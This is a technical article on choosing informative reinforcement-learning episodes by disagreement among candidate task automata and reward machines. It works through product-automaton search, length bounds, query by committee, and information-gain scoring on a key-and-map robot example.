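# Choosing informative episodes by disagreement among candidate task automata

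## Task automata, episodes and the candidates that remain

In reinforcement learning, an agent, usually a program that controls a robot or a game character, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Many tasks have steps that must be done in order, such as getting coffee and then taking it to the office. A small finite-state machine can describe such a task, and since about 2019 researchers have worked on agents that infer the machine from their own experience, so that engineers don't have to write it by hand.

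A few attempts seldom show which machine is right, because several may fit everything the agent has seen and still disagree about attempts it has not made. The agent could choose its next attempt so that these machines predict different outcomes, and the result would then rule out at least one of them. This is a form of active learning, an idea that is decades old, but few studies have applied it to tasks with an ordered structure.

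### Events and episodes

An *event* is a high-level happening that the agent can detect, such as picking up a key. Raw experience is much more detailed. In a standard test environment, an office on a grid of 12 by 9 cells, the raw state is the agent's position and each action is a move to a neighbouring cell. A function L maps each step, a triple of old state, action and new state, to the set of events that occur in it. For most steps that set is empty. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives a short example. The agent starts at cell (4,6), steps left onto the coffee machine at (3,6), steps back, and goes down twice to the office at (4,4). The resulting sequence is nothing, coffee, nothing, nothing, office.

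The literature calls L a labelling function, but from here on *label* means only the verdict on an episode. An *episode* is one run of the agent from start to end, treated as the sequence of events it produced. Its label is either "accepted" or "rejected", or the rewards received along the way. The labeller is whatever supplies the label, which may be the environment, an expert's behaviour, a program or a person.

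Leaving out the empty steps shortens the run above to "coffee, office". This is harmless only if duration does not matter. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a car that has to stop for exactly one time unit at some intersections, where an extra step of standing still changes the verdict. Most work also assumes that L makes no mistakes. Parac and colleagues drop that assumption because real sensors make mistakes, and an agent that misreads events will learn the wrong machine.

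In a toy example, a robot moves through a building that contains one key (k), one map (m) and a gate (g). It can pick up each item at most once, and the episode ends when it reaches the gate. The five possible episodes are g, kg, mg, kmg and mkg. So far the robot has tried kmg, which the environment accepted, and g, which the environment rejected.

### Task automata and the memory they supply

A *task automaton* is a finite-state machine that reads events and determines whether the agent did the task. When the verdict is yes or no, the machine is a deterministic finite automaton, or *DFA*. It has five parts: a finite set of states Q, an alphabet Σ of events, a transition function δ that gives the next state for each state and event, an initial state q₀, and a set F of accepting states. The DFA accepts an episode if the last event leaves it in a state in F.

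A machine with three states can represent the task "key first, then map". It starts in state 0, moves to state 1 when the robot picks up the key, and moves from state 1 to state 2 when the robot then picks up the map. Every other event leaves the state unchanged, and only state 2 accepts. The machine passes through states 0, 1, 2, 2 on kmg and accepts. It passes through 0, 0, 1, 1 on mkg and rejects, because the robot picked up the map before the key and there is no second map.

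A *reward machine* is a task automaton that gives a reward on each transition. For the same task, it has the same three states and gives a reward of 1 when the robot reaches the gate in state 2 and 0 on every other transition, so kmg receives the rewards 0, 0, 1. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) also define a more general version that gives a reward function in each state, and call the version that gives numbers a simple reward machine. Computer scientists have long called an automaton with an output on each transition a Mealy machine.

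A task automaton is useful when the reward depends on what the agent did earlier. Suppose the robot's raw state is only its position. Stepping through the gate then earns 1 or 0, depending on what the robot did before. A reward is *Markovian* if the latest step alone determines it, so this reward is not Markovian. Q-learning, the textbook algorithm, keeps one estimate of future reward for each pair of state and action, and that estimate cannot be right both before and after the robot has done its errands. Adding the items the robot is carrying to the raw state would fix this for a task like "bring both items", but not for "key first, then map", because a robot with both items looks the same whichever it picked up first.

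In either case, the agent can solve the problem by tracking the machine's state u along with its own state s and learning over the pairs (s, u). When the agent acts, the world moves to s′ with the same probability as before, and the machine moves to u′ = δ(u, L(s, a, s′)). The reward is Markovian again over these pairs, so the ordinary algorithms apply. With 100 cells and three machine states, the agent has 300 pairs to learn about, whereas the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes the machine as holding just enough memory for this purpose.

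The difference in practice can be large. In Xu and colleagues' traffic task, an agent that inferred a reward machine while training learned optimal behaviour within 100,000 steps. Q-learning on an augmented state and a deep hierarchical method still collected almost no reward after up to two million steps.

As Toro Icarte and colleagues note, finite machines can separate histories only by properties that regular expressions capture, so they cannot represent a task that depends on an unbounded count. An ordinary reward machine also cannot represent a reward with random noise. The key-and-map example involves neither unbounded counts nor noisy rewards.

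### Which automata fit the evidence

A *candidate* is an automaton that agrees with every label seen so far. A candidate DFA accepts the episodes labelled as accepted and rejects those labelled as rejected, while a candidate reward machine reproduces the rewards of each recorded episode exactly. Some authors use three verdicts. In *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning*, Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2020) require the automaton to end in its accepting state if the agent reached the goal, in its rejecting state if the agent failed for good, and in neither if the episode ended before either happened.

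The *candidate set*, known in machine learning as the version space, contains all candidates within the class of automata that the learner considers. The choice of class affects how many candidates remain. With two of five episodes labelled, there are eight ways to label the other three. If the designer knows that an extra item never spoils a success, an automaton that accepts kg or mg must also accept mkg. This rules out three of the eight, leaving five candidates. In the table, 1 means accepted and 0 means rejected.

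| Candidate | Task | kg | mg | mkg | States in smallest DFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | both items, in any order | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| A2 | key, then map | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| A3 | key | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| A4 | map | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A5 | either item | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The sizes are for DFAs that have to classify only complete episodes, which end at the gate, correctly. A DFA that also had to reject the unfinished episode km would need at least one more state.

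The four states of A1 stand for nothing, key only, map only, and both. A1 needs all four only if it must also reject kkg, in which the robot picks up the key twice. Our robot cannot do that, and a three-state machine that only counts items gives the five possible episodes the same labels as A1 does. Xu and colleagues mention in a footnote that several reward machines can encode the same reward function and differ only on sequences that the environment never permits. No episode can separate such machines, and their differences do not affect an agent that stays in that environment.

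Five candidates fit in a table, but real candidate sets are too large for one. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, studied a robot on a 4 by 4 grid that shuttles between a pickup and a drop-off point while avoiding a danger zone. Given only how an expert acts after histories of up to three steps, their program found more than 150,000 machines that fitted. In a second task, a patrol of four rooms, histories of up to six steps left 1,152. These totals are somewhat inflated because the program also had to infer which cells trigger which events, and because it counted copies that differ only in the names of their states and events (the true answer to the patrol task appears 36 times). Even so, consulting the whole set before every decision would be impractical. For the shuttle task, Shehab and colleagues kept 10,000 machines and used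 a random 50 or 100 of them to evaluate the possible queries.

A *committee* is the small group of candidates that the learner keeps and lets vote. The name comes from *Query by Committee*, by Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky. Their method draws the members at random from the version space and looks for an input that half of them would classify one way and half the other.

### Three ways to ask

*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) describes the kinds of question a learner might ask a teacher, two of which recur throughout the work on automata. In a *membership query*, the learner asks for the label of one chosen event sequence, such as whether kg counts as success. The robot can get the same answer by carrying out kg and checking for the reward. However, a person can also give an opinion about kkg, while the robot can only try *reachable* episodes, those it has some chance of producing.

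In an *equivalence query*, the learner proposes a whole automaton and asks whether it is right. If it is wrong, the teacher returns a counterexample, which is a sequence on which the proposed automaton and the true one differ. For example, if the learner proposes A5 and the truth is A1, the counterexample will be kg or mg. The learner cannot choose which one it receives, and Angluin requires a method to succeed with any counterexample. Few teachers can answer equivalence queries, so learners usually use a substitute that Angluin also describes. They test the proposal on randomly drawn examples and treat it as correct if it gets them all right.

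With a *preference query*, the learner asks the teacher which of two episodes is better. How much the answer reveals depends on what the learner assumes about the teacher. Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*, assume that the teacher prefers one sequence exactly when the true automaton gives it the higher output, and otherwise calls the two equal. Under that assumption, "kg is better than mg" leaves only A3. Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries*, assume only that the teacher never prefers a rejected episode to an accepted one. A teacher might then prefer kg for its shorter route even if both episodes succeed or both fail, so the same answer eliminates only A4. The weaker assumption seems safer to me with human teachers, but the learner learns less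 from each answer.

### Waiting and choosing

In much of the work on learning reward machines, the part of the program that infers the machine makes no queries and uses whatever episodes it gets. Xu and colleagues call this setting passive. Their agent holds a single hypothesis, the smallest reward machine that fits the stored episodes, and infers a new one only when an episode's rewards contradict it. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues likewise relearn the automaton only when it misclassifies a run.

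A robot in that position might settle on A5, which ties with A3 and A4 for smallest. It has already earned a reward for kmg, so if it seeks reward, it has good reason to do kmg again. All five candidates and the environment accept kmg, so no contradiction arises, and the robot can keep repeating it forever without learning whether it needed the map.

Learning agents usually take some random actions, and the convergence proof of Xu and colleagues relies on enough exploration. But the proof guarantees convergence only in the limit, so it may take many episodes. If 98 episodes in 100 are kmg and the rest are split evenly among the other four, kg occurs once in 200 episodes on average. Random testing of the hypothesis would not help much either. If A1 is the true automaton, A5 mislabels two of the five possible episodes but still gives the right label 99 times in 100, because the robot rarely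 produces those two.

A robot that chooses its episodes can do kg next. If the environment accepts it, A3 and A5 remain; if not, A1, A2 and A4 remain. Either way, one episode eliminates at least two candidates. A *distinguishing episode* is one that at least two candidates label differently. The episodes kg, mg and mkg all qualify, but kmg does not, so repeating it would eliminate no candidates.

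The same contrast appears at larger scale in the patrol task of Shehab and colleagues, which began with 1,152 candidate machines. By the time histories reached 13 steps, queries chosen by a committee of 200 had eliminated all but the renamed copies of the true machine in 96.6% of 30 trials, while randomly chosen queries still left 378 machines on average. The task used a 4 by 4 grid and gave full access to the expert's policy, which is more information than a labeller would usually provide. More generally, random queries stall because, as the remaining candidates grow more alike, a random input is less and less likely to be one on which they differ. Seung and colleagues had already worked this out for much simpler learners.

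How can an agent find a distinguishing episode among all the sequences it might produce, and which one should it prefer? How many episodes does this choice save, after accounting for the effort of keeping the candidates? Can the agent carry out the episode, or get a reliable verdict from a person instead? When is the answer not worth having, or the attempt too dangerous?

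## Episodes on which two candidates disagree

The *language* of a DFA A, written Acc(A), is the set of event sequences that A accepts. A sequence distinguishes A from B exactly when one automaton accepts it and the other rejects it. The set of all such sequences is the symmetric difference of the two languages, (Acc(A) \ Acc(B)) ∪ (Acc(B) \ Acc(A)).

*Active Automata Learning with Advice* (Fica and Otop, 2025) defines the counterexample to an equivalence query in the same way. Finding a counterexample requires a teacher because the true language is unknown. But when a learner has two candidates, both of their languages are known, so it can compute a distinguishing sequence before the robot moves.

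### Running two automata in parallel

The learner feeds the same events to both automata and records the pair of states (p, q) they are in. An event e moves the pair to (δ_A(p, e), δ_B(q, e)). These pairs are the states of the *product automaton*.

The learner searches the product breadth-first. It starts from the pair of initial states, visits every pair one event away, then every new pair two events away, and so on. It stops at the first pair in which one automaton accepts and the other rejects, and the events that led there form a shortest distinguishing sequence. If it runs out of new pairs first, the two automata accept the same language.

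A1 ("both items, in any order") has the states *nothing*, *key*, *map* and *both*, and A2 ("key, then map") has the states 0, 1 and 2. Each accepts only in the last state listed. The gate event g changes neither automaton's state.

1. The search starts at (nothing, 0), where both automata reject.
2. After one event, k leads to (key, 1) and m leads to (map, 0). Both automata still reject.
3. After two events, km leads to (both, 2), where both accept, and mk leads to (both, 1), where A1 accepts and A2 rejects. The search stops.

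The result is mk. The robot's episodes end at the gate, so the complete episode is mkg. It is the only one of the five possible episodes that separates A1 from A2.

### How long a distinguishing sequence can be

Two DFAs with n₁ and n₂ states have n₁n₂ pairs of states, and a shortest path never visits a pair twice. The shortest distinguishing sequence therefore has at most n₁n₂ − 1 events, which is 11 for A1 and A2. Demaine, Eisenstat and colleagues (2011) point out in *Remarks on Separating Words* that the best possible bound is n₁ + n₂ − 2, which is 5 for A1 and A2.

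Bordais and Neider (2025), in *Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting*, prove that if two candidates with n₁ and n₂ states disagree on any episode, they disagree on one of at most n₁ + n₂ − 2 events. The proof pools the states of both candidates and groups two states together if no continuation of up to i events leads to acceptance from one and rejection from the other. For i = 0 there are two groups, the accepting states and the rejecting states. Each time i increases by one, either a group splits or nothing changes. After a round with no split, no group splits again, because each round's splits depend only on the previous grouping. There can be at most n₁ + n₂ groups, so at most n₁ + n₂ − 2 rounds produce a split. If the two initial states ever separate, they therefore do so within that many events.

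Bordais and Neider also describe pairs of automata that reach the bound. In a small instance, a robot rings a bell. One automaton has three states and accepts exactly one ring. The other cycles through four states and accepts 1, 5, 9 rings and so on. They first differ on five rings, which is the bound of 3 + 4 − 2.

Finding a shortest distinguishing sequence takes polynomial time, but finding a compact description of the difference is harder. Martens (2023), in *Deciding minimal distinguishing DFAs is NP-complete*, gives an example with a single event, a, in which the shortest distinguishing sequence is seven a's. The difference can be described more simply: one automaton accepts every odd number of a's and the other rejects at least one. A DFA with two states can express "an odd number". Martens proves that deciding whether a DFA within a given number of states can describe such a difference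 is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. A robot needs only one distinguishing sequence to eliminate a candidate, so it can avoid this harder problem.

### A whole committee

The construction also works for a committee if each joint state lists the current state of every member. For A1 to A5, the joint machine has 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 96 possible states, but a search from the start state reaches only five of them. In the table, "yes" means that A3, A4 or A5 has moved to its accepting state.

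| Events so far | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | A5 | Who accepts if the robot now goes to the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | nothing | 0 | no | no | no | nobody |
| k | key | 1 | yes | no | yes | A3, A5 |
| m | map | 0 | no | yes | yes | A4, A5 |
| km | both | 2 | yes | yes | yes | all five |
| mk | both | 1 | yes | yes | yes | all except A2 |

The other 91 combinations never occur because all five automata read the same events. A1's state records which items the robot has picked up, and this determines the states of A3, A4 and A5. It also determines the state of A2 unless the robot has both items, when A2 may be in state 1 or 2. This makes 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 5 joint states. A robot that could pick up items repeatedly would reach no others, since mkm leads to the same joint state as km.

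One search of the joint machine thus finds all three distinguishing episodes, kg, mg and mkg, along with every automaton's verdict on each. The search can become large when the committee's members have less in common. Ten automata with five states each have 5¹⁰ possible joint states, nearly ten million, and the search may reach many of them.

A learner that needs only one distinguishing sequence can avoid the joint machine by comparing one member with each of the others. If that member accepts the same language as all of them, the whole committee agrees. The length bound for pairs still applies, because a sequence that separates two members also splits the committee. The learner can also pool the states of all members, 13 in total for A1 to A5, and split them into groups as in the proof above. Martens mentions an algorithm by Smetsers, Moerman and Jansen that finds shortest separating sequences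 about as fast as the best known method can test whether two DFAs are equivalent.

Finding a sequence that produces a particular split is much harder. Suppose the learner needs a sequence that five given members accept and the other five reject. Swapping the accepting and rejecting states of the second five turns this into the problem of deciding whether all ten DFAs accept some sequence in common. Martens cites a 1977 proof by Kozen that this problem is NP-hard when the number of DFAs can grow.

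### Disagreements that the robot can never see

The search does not yet account for what the robot can do. For example, suppose we compare A1 with the earlier three-state automaton that only counts items. After k the pair is (key, 1), and after a second k it is (key, 2), where the counter accepts and A1 rejects. The search returns kk, which is useless to a robot in a building with one key.

To avoid this, the learner can add the environment to the product. Each state is then a triple consisting of the state of A1, the state of the counter, and the items still in the building. The event k is available only while the key is still there. The search visits four triples before the gate (nothing taken, key taken, map taken, both taken), finds that both automata give the same verdict in each, and ends when no triples are left to visit. A1 and the counter have different languages, but they are *equivalent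 relative to this environment*.

This equivalence may not hold in another building. In a building with two keys, the robot can carry out kkg, which A1 and the counter label differently. A robot that settled on the counter in the first building could be wrong about the task in the second.

Xu and colleagues met such a case in their traffic task. In one typical run, their agent learned a reward machine that differed from the true one but gave the same rewards on every reachable sequence. *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that any machine that matches the true one on the reachable sequences is a valid answer. In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (2025), Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay infer the machine from an expert's actions instead of from rewards. Their criterion is still looser, since it treats two machines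 as equivalent if they lead to the same optimal behaviour in the given environment.

Disagreements can also go unobserved because every episode is too long. *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) proves that if two DFAs with at most s states disagree on only finitely many sequences, each of those sequences has fewer than 2s − 1 events. For automata with at most ten states, the limit is 18 events. A robot whose episodes all contained 20 events could never observe such a disagreement.

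A reachable sequence may still be very unlikely. In the office task of Xu and colleagues, the robot slips to each of the two neighbouring cells with probability 0.05. An episode that depends on three particular slips is reachable, but the robot will produce it only about once in 8,000 attempts, even if it does everything else right.

### How long a reachable disagreement can be

The bound n₁ + n₂ − 2 no longer holds when the sequence has to be reachable, because the short sequences may be the ones that the environment rules out. Lemma 4 of Xu and colleagues gives a replacement for reward machines. If A and B give different rewards on some reachable sequence, they also do so on a reachable sequence of length at most

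2^|M| × (|A| + |B| + 2) − 1,

where |M| is the number of states in the environment and |A| and |B| are the numbers of states in the machines. The length counts every step, including steps on which no event occurs.

The proof turns everything into DFAs:

1. Each reward machine becomes a DFA that reads pairs of an event and a reward. It accepts as long as each reward is the one that the machine would give, and otherwise falls into one extra rejecting state. This gives |A| + 1 and |B| + 1 states.
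2. The environment becomes a DFA that accepts exactly the reachable sequences. The same events can leave the robot in any of several cells, so each state of this DFA has to be a *set* of cells where the robot might be. There are up to 2^|M| such sets.
3. The product of the environment with each reward machine has up to 2^|M|(|A| + 1) and 2^|M|(|B| + 1) states. Xu and colleagues then apply a textbook bound for two DFAs, the sum of their sizes minus one, which gives the formula.

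The bound's exponent therefore includes the number of environment states. For the office grid of 108 cells and two machines of four states each, the bound is about 3 × 10³³ steps.

*Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning* proves a far smaller bound, |M|(|A| + 1)(|B| + 1), by combining both machines and the environment in a single product. Because the machines share the environment, the proof needs only one path that ends with them giving different rewards, and it can follow the robot's actual cell instead of a set of possible cells. If the path visits the same combination of cell and machine states twice, cutting out the loop leaves a shorter path that still ends in the disagreement. In the office example, the bound is 108 × 5 × 5 = 2,700 steps. Shehab and colleagues use a similar loop-cutting argument to bound the histories they need from an expert.

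Xu and colleagues use Lemma 4 in their convergence proof, not to search for a distinguishing episode. The lemma gives how long episodes must be for random exploration to eventually produce one. In their experiments, they ignored this requirement and capped office episodes at 1,000 steps, which is below even the smaller bound, but the agent still learned optimal behaviour within 150,000 training steps. Both formulas cover the worst possible environment and are a poor guide to a typical one. In the key-and-map building, three events are enough to separate any two of the five candidates.

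### Different rewards, same total

A DFA gives one verdict per episode, but a reward machine gives a reward at every step, so we can compare two reward machines step by step or by their total reward over an episode. Lemma 4 compares them step by step. Two machines can give different rewards at some steps and still give the same total.

Suppose R1 gives a reward of 1 when the robot picks up the key, while R2 gives a reward of 1 when the robot reaches the gate with the key. On kg, R1 gives the rewards 1, 0 and R2 gives 0, 1, so both totals are 1. The totals match on all five possible episodes, since each is 1 if the robot picks up the key and 0 otherwise. A robot that observes every reward can therefore tell R1 from R2 as soon as it picks up the key, but one that receives only the total at the end of an episode can never tell them apart.

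Reinforcement learning often discounts later rewards, which can reveal the difference. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, and the gate is one step after the key, R1 gives a total of 1 and R2 gives 0.9. But discounting does not separate every pair. With a factor of 0.5, the reward sequences (1, 0) and (0, 2) both have a discounted total of 1.

The search depends on whether the labeller gives a reward for each step or only the total for the episode. With step-by-step rewards, the learner stops at the first event to which the two machines assign different rewards. With totals, it also has to track the difference between the two machines' running sums and look for a complete episode that ends with a nonzero difference. This enlarges the search, because the same pair of machine states can occur with many different running differences.

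Rewards during the episode also let the robot change its plan partway through. Software testers use *adaptive distinguishing sequences*, in which each input depends on the outputs so far, to find which of several known states a machine started in. Frohme (2019), in *Active Automata Learning with Adaptive Distinguishing Sequences*, uses them to reduce how often a learner has to reset the system it is studying. If a learner pools its candidate reward machines into one large machine, finding the true candidate amounts to finding the initial state, so a single well-planned episode could in principle identify it. Frohme warns that such a sequence may not exist. None exists for A1 to A5, because a single yes-or-no verdict at the gate can only divide the five candidates into two groups.

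## Ranking episodes by votes and by expected information gain

The search of the joint machine found three distinguishing episodes for A1 to A5, but the robot can carry out only one at a time. To choose among kg, mg and mkg, the learner needs a score for each.

The usual scores start from a weighted vote. The learner gives each candidate A a weight P(A), the probability that A is the true automaton, and the weights add up to 1. For an episode e, let p be the total weight of the candidates that accept e. With equal weights of 1/5, p is 2/5 for kg, because A3 and A5 accept it. It is also 2/5 for mg, while it is 4/5 for mkg and 1 for kmg.

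### Votes and eliminated candidates

*Query by committee* draws a committee of candidates at random and picks the episode on which their vote is closest to a tie. Seung and colleagues call this the "principle of maximal disagreement". If the committee includes every candidate, the method picks the episode with the smallest |p − 1/2|, which here is kg or mg. A small committee can miss a good episode. For example, A1, A2 and A4 all reject kg, so a committee of those three would give kg the lowest possible score.

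In *Information, prediction, and query by committee*, Freund, Seung and colleagues reduce the committee to two members and use it as a filter. Unlabelled inputs arrive at random. For each one, the learner draws two hypotheses that fit the labels so far and asks for the label only if they disagree. The probability of asking is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.48 for kg and mg, 0.32 for mkg and 0 for kmg. A filter suits a learner that gets inputs without effort but needs work to label them, for example when a person has to judge recorded episodes. A robot that has to carry out each episode itself would do better to compute the best one directly.

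*Volume removal* scores an episode by how much weight its label will eliminate on average. With probability p the label is "accepted", which eliminates a weight of 1 − p. With probability 1 − p it is "rejected", which eliminates p. The expected removal is therefore

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p) = 1 − p² − (1 − p)².

This is 0.48 for kg, or 2.4 of the five candidates, and 0.32 for mkg, or 1.6 candidates. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) calls the same rule generalized binary search, because a tied vote halves the candidate set.

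Volume removal and the two-member committee have the same formula because, if one of the two members is the true automaton, the label eliminates the other exactly when the two disagree.

### Uncertainty in bits

*Uncertainty sampling* picks the episode whose label is hardest to predict. One way to measure this is the entropy of the predicted label,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

It is 1 bit when p = 1/2, as for a fair coin, and 0 when all candidates agree.

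*Expected information gain* measures uncertainty about the automaton instead of the label. The statistician Lindley proposed it in 1956 for experiments whose purpose is to gain knowledge, not to reach a decision. The uncertainty about the automaton is H(A) = −Σ P(A) log₂ P(A), summed over the candidates, and the gain is the average amount by which a label y reduces it:

EIG(e) = H(A) − Σ_y P(y | e) H(A | y, e).

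With five equally likely candidates, H(A) is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. If the environment accepts kg, two candidates remain and the uncertainty is 1 bit. If it rejects kg, three remain and the uncertainty is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The average is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1.58 = 1.35 bits, so kg has an expected gain of 0.97 bits.

This calculation requires new weights for every possible label of every episode. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, avoid this by rearranging the formula. The joint uncertainty about the automaton and the label is the same whichever the learner considers first, so

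H(A) + H(y | A) = H(y) + H(A | y).

Moving terms across gives H(A) − H(A | y) = H(y) − H(y | A), and therefore

EIG(e) = H(y | e) − Σ_A P(A) H(y | e, A).

Houlsby and colleagues call this form BALD, for Bayesian active learning by disagreement. It takes the uncertainty of the predicted label and subtracts the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the true automaton. The label has only a few possible values, so both quantities are easy to compute even with many thousands of candidates.

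A DFA either accepts or rejects each episode. If the labeller makes no mistakes, the true automaton determines the label, so H(y | e, A) is 0 for every candidate A. The expected information gain is therefore EIG(e) = H(p), the entropy of the weighted vote, which makes ranking by information gain the same as uncertainty sampling. H(p) and the removal score 2p(1 − p) are both symmetric around p = 1/2 and fall as p moves away from it, so they give the same ranking, with the episodes that split the vote most evenly ranked highest.

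| Episode | Weight that accepts (p) | Expected removal | Information gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| kg | 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| mg | 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| mkg | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| kmg | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two-member filter also does fairly well on this measure. If the five possible episodes arrive equally often, those that pass the filter provide 0.91 bits on average, compared with 0.53 for an episode picked at random. Freund and colleagues found a similar figure for the high-low game, in which the learner locates an unknown number between 0 and 1 by asking whether it lies above or below chosen points. The filter gains 0.84 bits per query in that game, compared with 1 bit for always asking about the midpoint.

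The learner must recompute the scores after every label. If the environment accepts kg, both remaining candidates accept mkg, so its score drops from 0.72 to 0 while the score of mg rises to 1. If the environment rejects kg, mkg and mg both score 0.92 bits. Bonilla, Zhao and Steinberg (2026), in *Causal Preference Elicitation*, tested skipping this step. Their program asks a simulated expert which genes in a set of 50 directly affect which others. A version that ranked all its questions once, at the start, was competitive with few questions but soon stopped improving, while the version that recomputed the ranking kept improving.

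Golovin and colleagues divide each test's score by its cost, which can break ties such as the one between kg and mg. If time is the cost and fetching the key takes twice as long as fetching the map, mg ranks higher. None of these scores depends on what the learner will use the automaton for. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) show in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* that information about a model need not improve the predictions that matter.

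### Unequal weights

Designers often consider simple tasks more likely than complicated ones. If each extra state halves a candidate's weight, A1, which has four states, has weight 1/15, A2 has 2/15, and A3, A4 and A5 have 4/15 each. The total weight of the candidates that accept kg rises from 2/5 to 8/15, which is closer to a tie, so the gain from kg rises to almost 1 bit. The gain from mkg falls to 0.57 bits, because only A2 rejects it and A2 now has less weight.

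Other weights can reverse the ranking. If the designer thinks the order of the errands probably matters, A2 might get a weight of 1/2 and the others 1/8 each. The weighted vote on mkg is then tied and gives 1 bit of information, while kg gives 0.81. The head count on mkg is still four to one, so a learner that ignored the weights would choose the less informative episode. A committee accounts for the weights if the learner draws its members according to their weights.

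The scores are averages over the learner's own weights, so an episode with a high score may reveal little if the designer has misjudged which tasks are likely.

### Labels with more than two values

A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* that the same limit applies to a preference between two options. A label with r possible values can carry up to log₂ r bits. *Multi-answer Constrained Optimal Querying* (2024) illustrates this with a version of the game Battleship in which two players hide their ships on one board and a third bombs it. If the third player learns whose ship a bomb has hit, each attempt has three possible results and yields up to 1.58 bits. Open questions can yield far more, such as asking for the position of a ship's top-left corner, an example from *Loose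 LIPS Sink Ships* (2024).

Reward machines can benefit from this. *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2020) considers tasks with finitely many reward values. If there are r values and the robot sees a reward at each of n steps, the label has up to rⁿ possible values and can carry up to n log₂ r bits, but the expected information gain cannot exceed the learner's uncertainty about the machine.

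R1 gives 1 for the key at pick-up, R2 gives 1 for it at the gate, and a third machine, R3, gives 2 for it at the gate. On kg, they produce the reward sequences (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 2). If the three are equally likely, a robot that sees every reward gains 1.58 bits and can identify the machine after one episode. The totals are 1, 1 and 2, so a robot that sees only the total gains 0.92 bits on average. A robot that sees only whether it earned anything gains no information, because all three machines give some reward.

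When labels can take more than two values, volume removal and information gain can rank episodes differently even without noise. They are equivalent in general only for yes-or-no labels, although Golovin and colleagues describe them as equivalent in the noise-free case. If p_y is the weight of the candidates that predict label y, the expected weight removed is 1 − Σ p_y² and the information gain is −Σ p_y log₂ p_y. With ten equally likely candidates, an episode that splits them five to five eliminates 5 on average and gains 1 bit. One that splits them into groups of seven, two and one eliminates 4.6 on average but gains 1.16 bits, so it ranks lower by volume removal and higher by information gain.

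### A labeller who makes mistakes

If labels can be wrong, the learner cannot safely eliminate a candidate after one contradiction and can only lower its weight. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple model of such errors in a version of Battleship where one player asks yes-or-no questions about hidden ships and another answers. Each answer has the same probability ε of being wrong.

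Applied to episodes, this means that the label is "accepted" with probability (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), which equals ε + (1 − 2ε)p. Even someone who knew the true automaton would still be unsure whether the labeller had made a mistake, and that uncertainty is H(ε). The BALD form then gives

EIG(e) = H(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − H(ε).

If the labeller is wrong 10% of the time, H(ε) is 0.47 bits, so a yes-or-no label can provide at most 0.53 bits. For kg, the label is "accepted" with probability 0.42, and the gain is 0.98 − 0.47 = 0.51 bits, a little over half the gain with a perfect labeller. The gain from mkg falls from 0.72 to 0.36 bits, and the gain from kmg is still zero.

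After a label, the learner multiplies each candidate's weight by 1 − ε if the candidate agrees with the label and by ε if it disagrees, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If the labeller accepts kg, A3 and A5 rise from 0.2 to 0.43 each, while A1, A2 and A4 fall to 0.05 each. Repeating kg would give no information with a perfect labeller, but here a second label is expected to give 0.28 bits. The robot should still do mg next, because it is expected to give 0.53 bits.

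The value of repeating a question depends on the labeller's errors being independent from one answer to the next. Naghshvar, Javidi and Chaudhuri (2013) assume this in *Noisy Bayesian Active Learning*. If a person misunderstands the task and always gives the same wrong answer about kg, asking again is useless. To handle persistent errors, Golovin and colleagues replace each candidate with several copies, one for each possible pattern of mistakes. Volume removal can then choose episodes poorly, because a label may eliminate many copies without ruling out any of the original candidates.

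Errors that are equally likely on every episode and in both directions shrink all the scores but do not change the ranking for a given set of weights, so the episode with the most even split still ranks first. A learner that uses the wrong error rate ε will therefore still choose the right next episode, but it will then change the weights too much or too little, which can affect later choices. Grand and colleagues fixed ε at 0.1, based on the measured accuracy of the language model that answered the questions, and suggest estimating it separately for each labeller.

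An even split among the candidates is no longer the most informative when the labeller's errors go mostly one way. Suppose a labeller misses 20% of successes but never approves a failure. An episode that two of five candidates accept then has an expected information gain of 0.62 bits, compared with 0.57 for one that three of five accept. With a perfect labeller, the two would be equal. The episode that fewer candidates accept is more informative because the labeller makes mistakes only on successes, and that episode is less likely to be a success.

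### Episodes on which the labeller guesses

The rules differ most when some episodes are harder to judge than others. Suppose a person mislabels kg and mg 10% of the time, but loses track of the longer episodes, mkg and kmg, and tosses a coin to label them. The learner uses these error rates to predict the labels it will receive, and computes the three scores from those predictions.

| Score | kg or mg | mkg or kmg |
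|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty sampling (entropy of the label, in bits) | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Volume removal | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Information gain (bits) | 0.51 | 0 |

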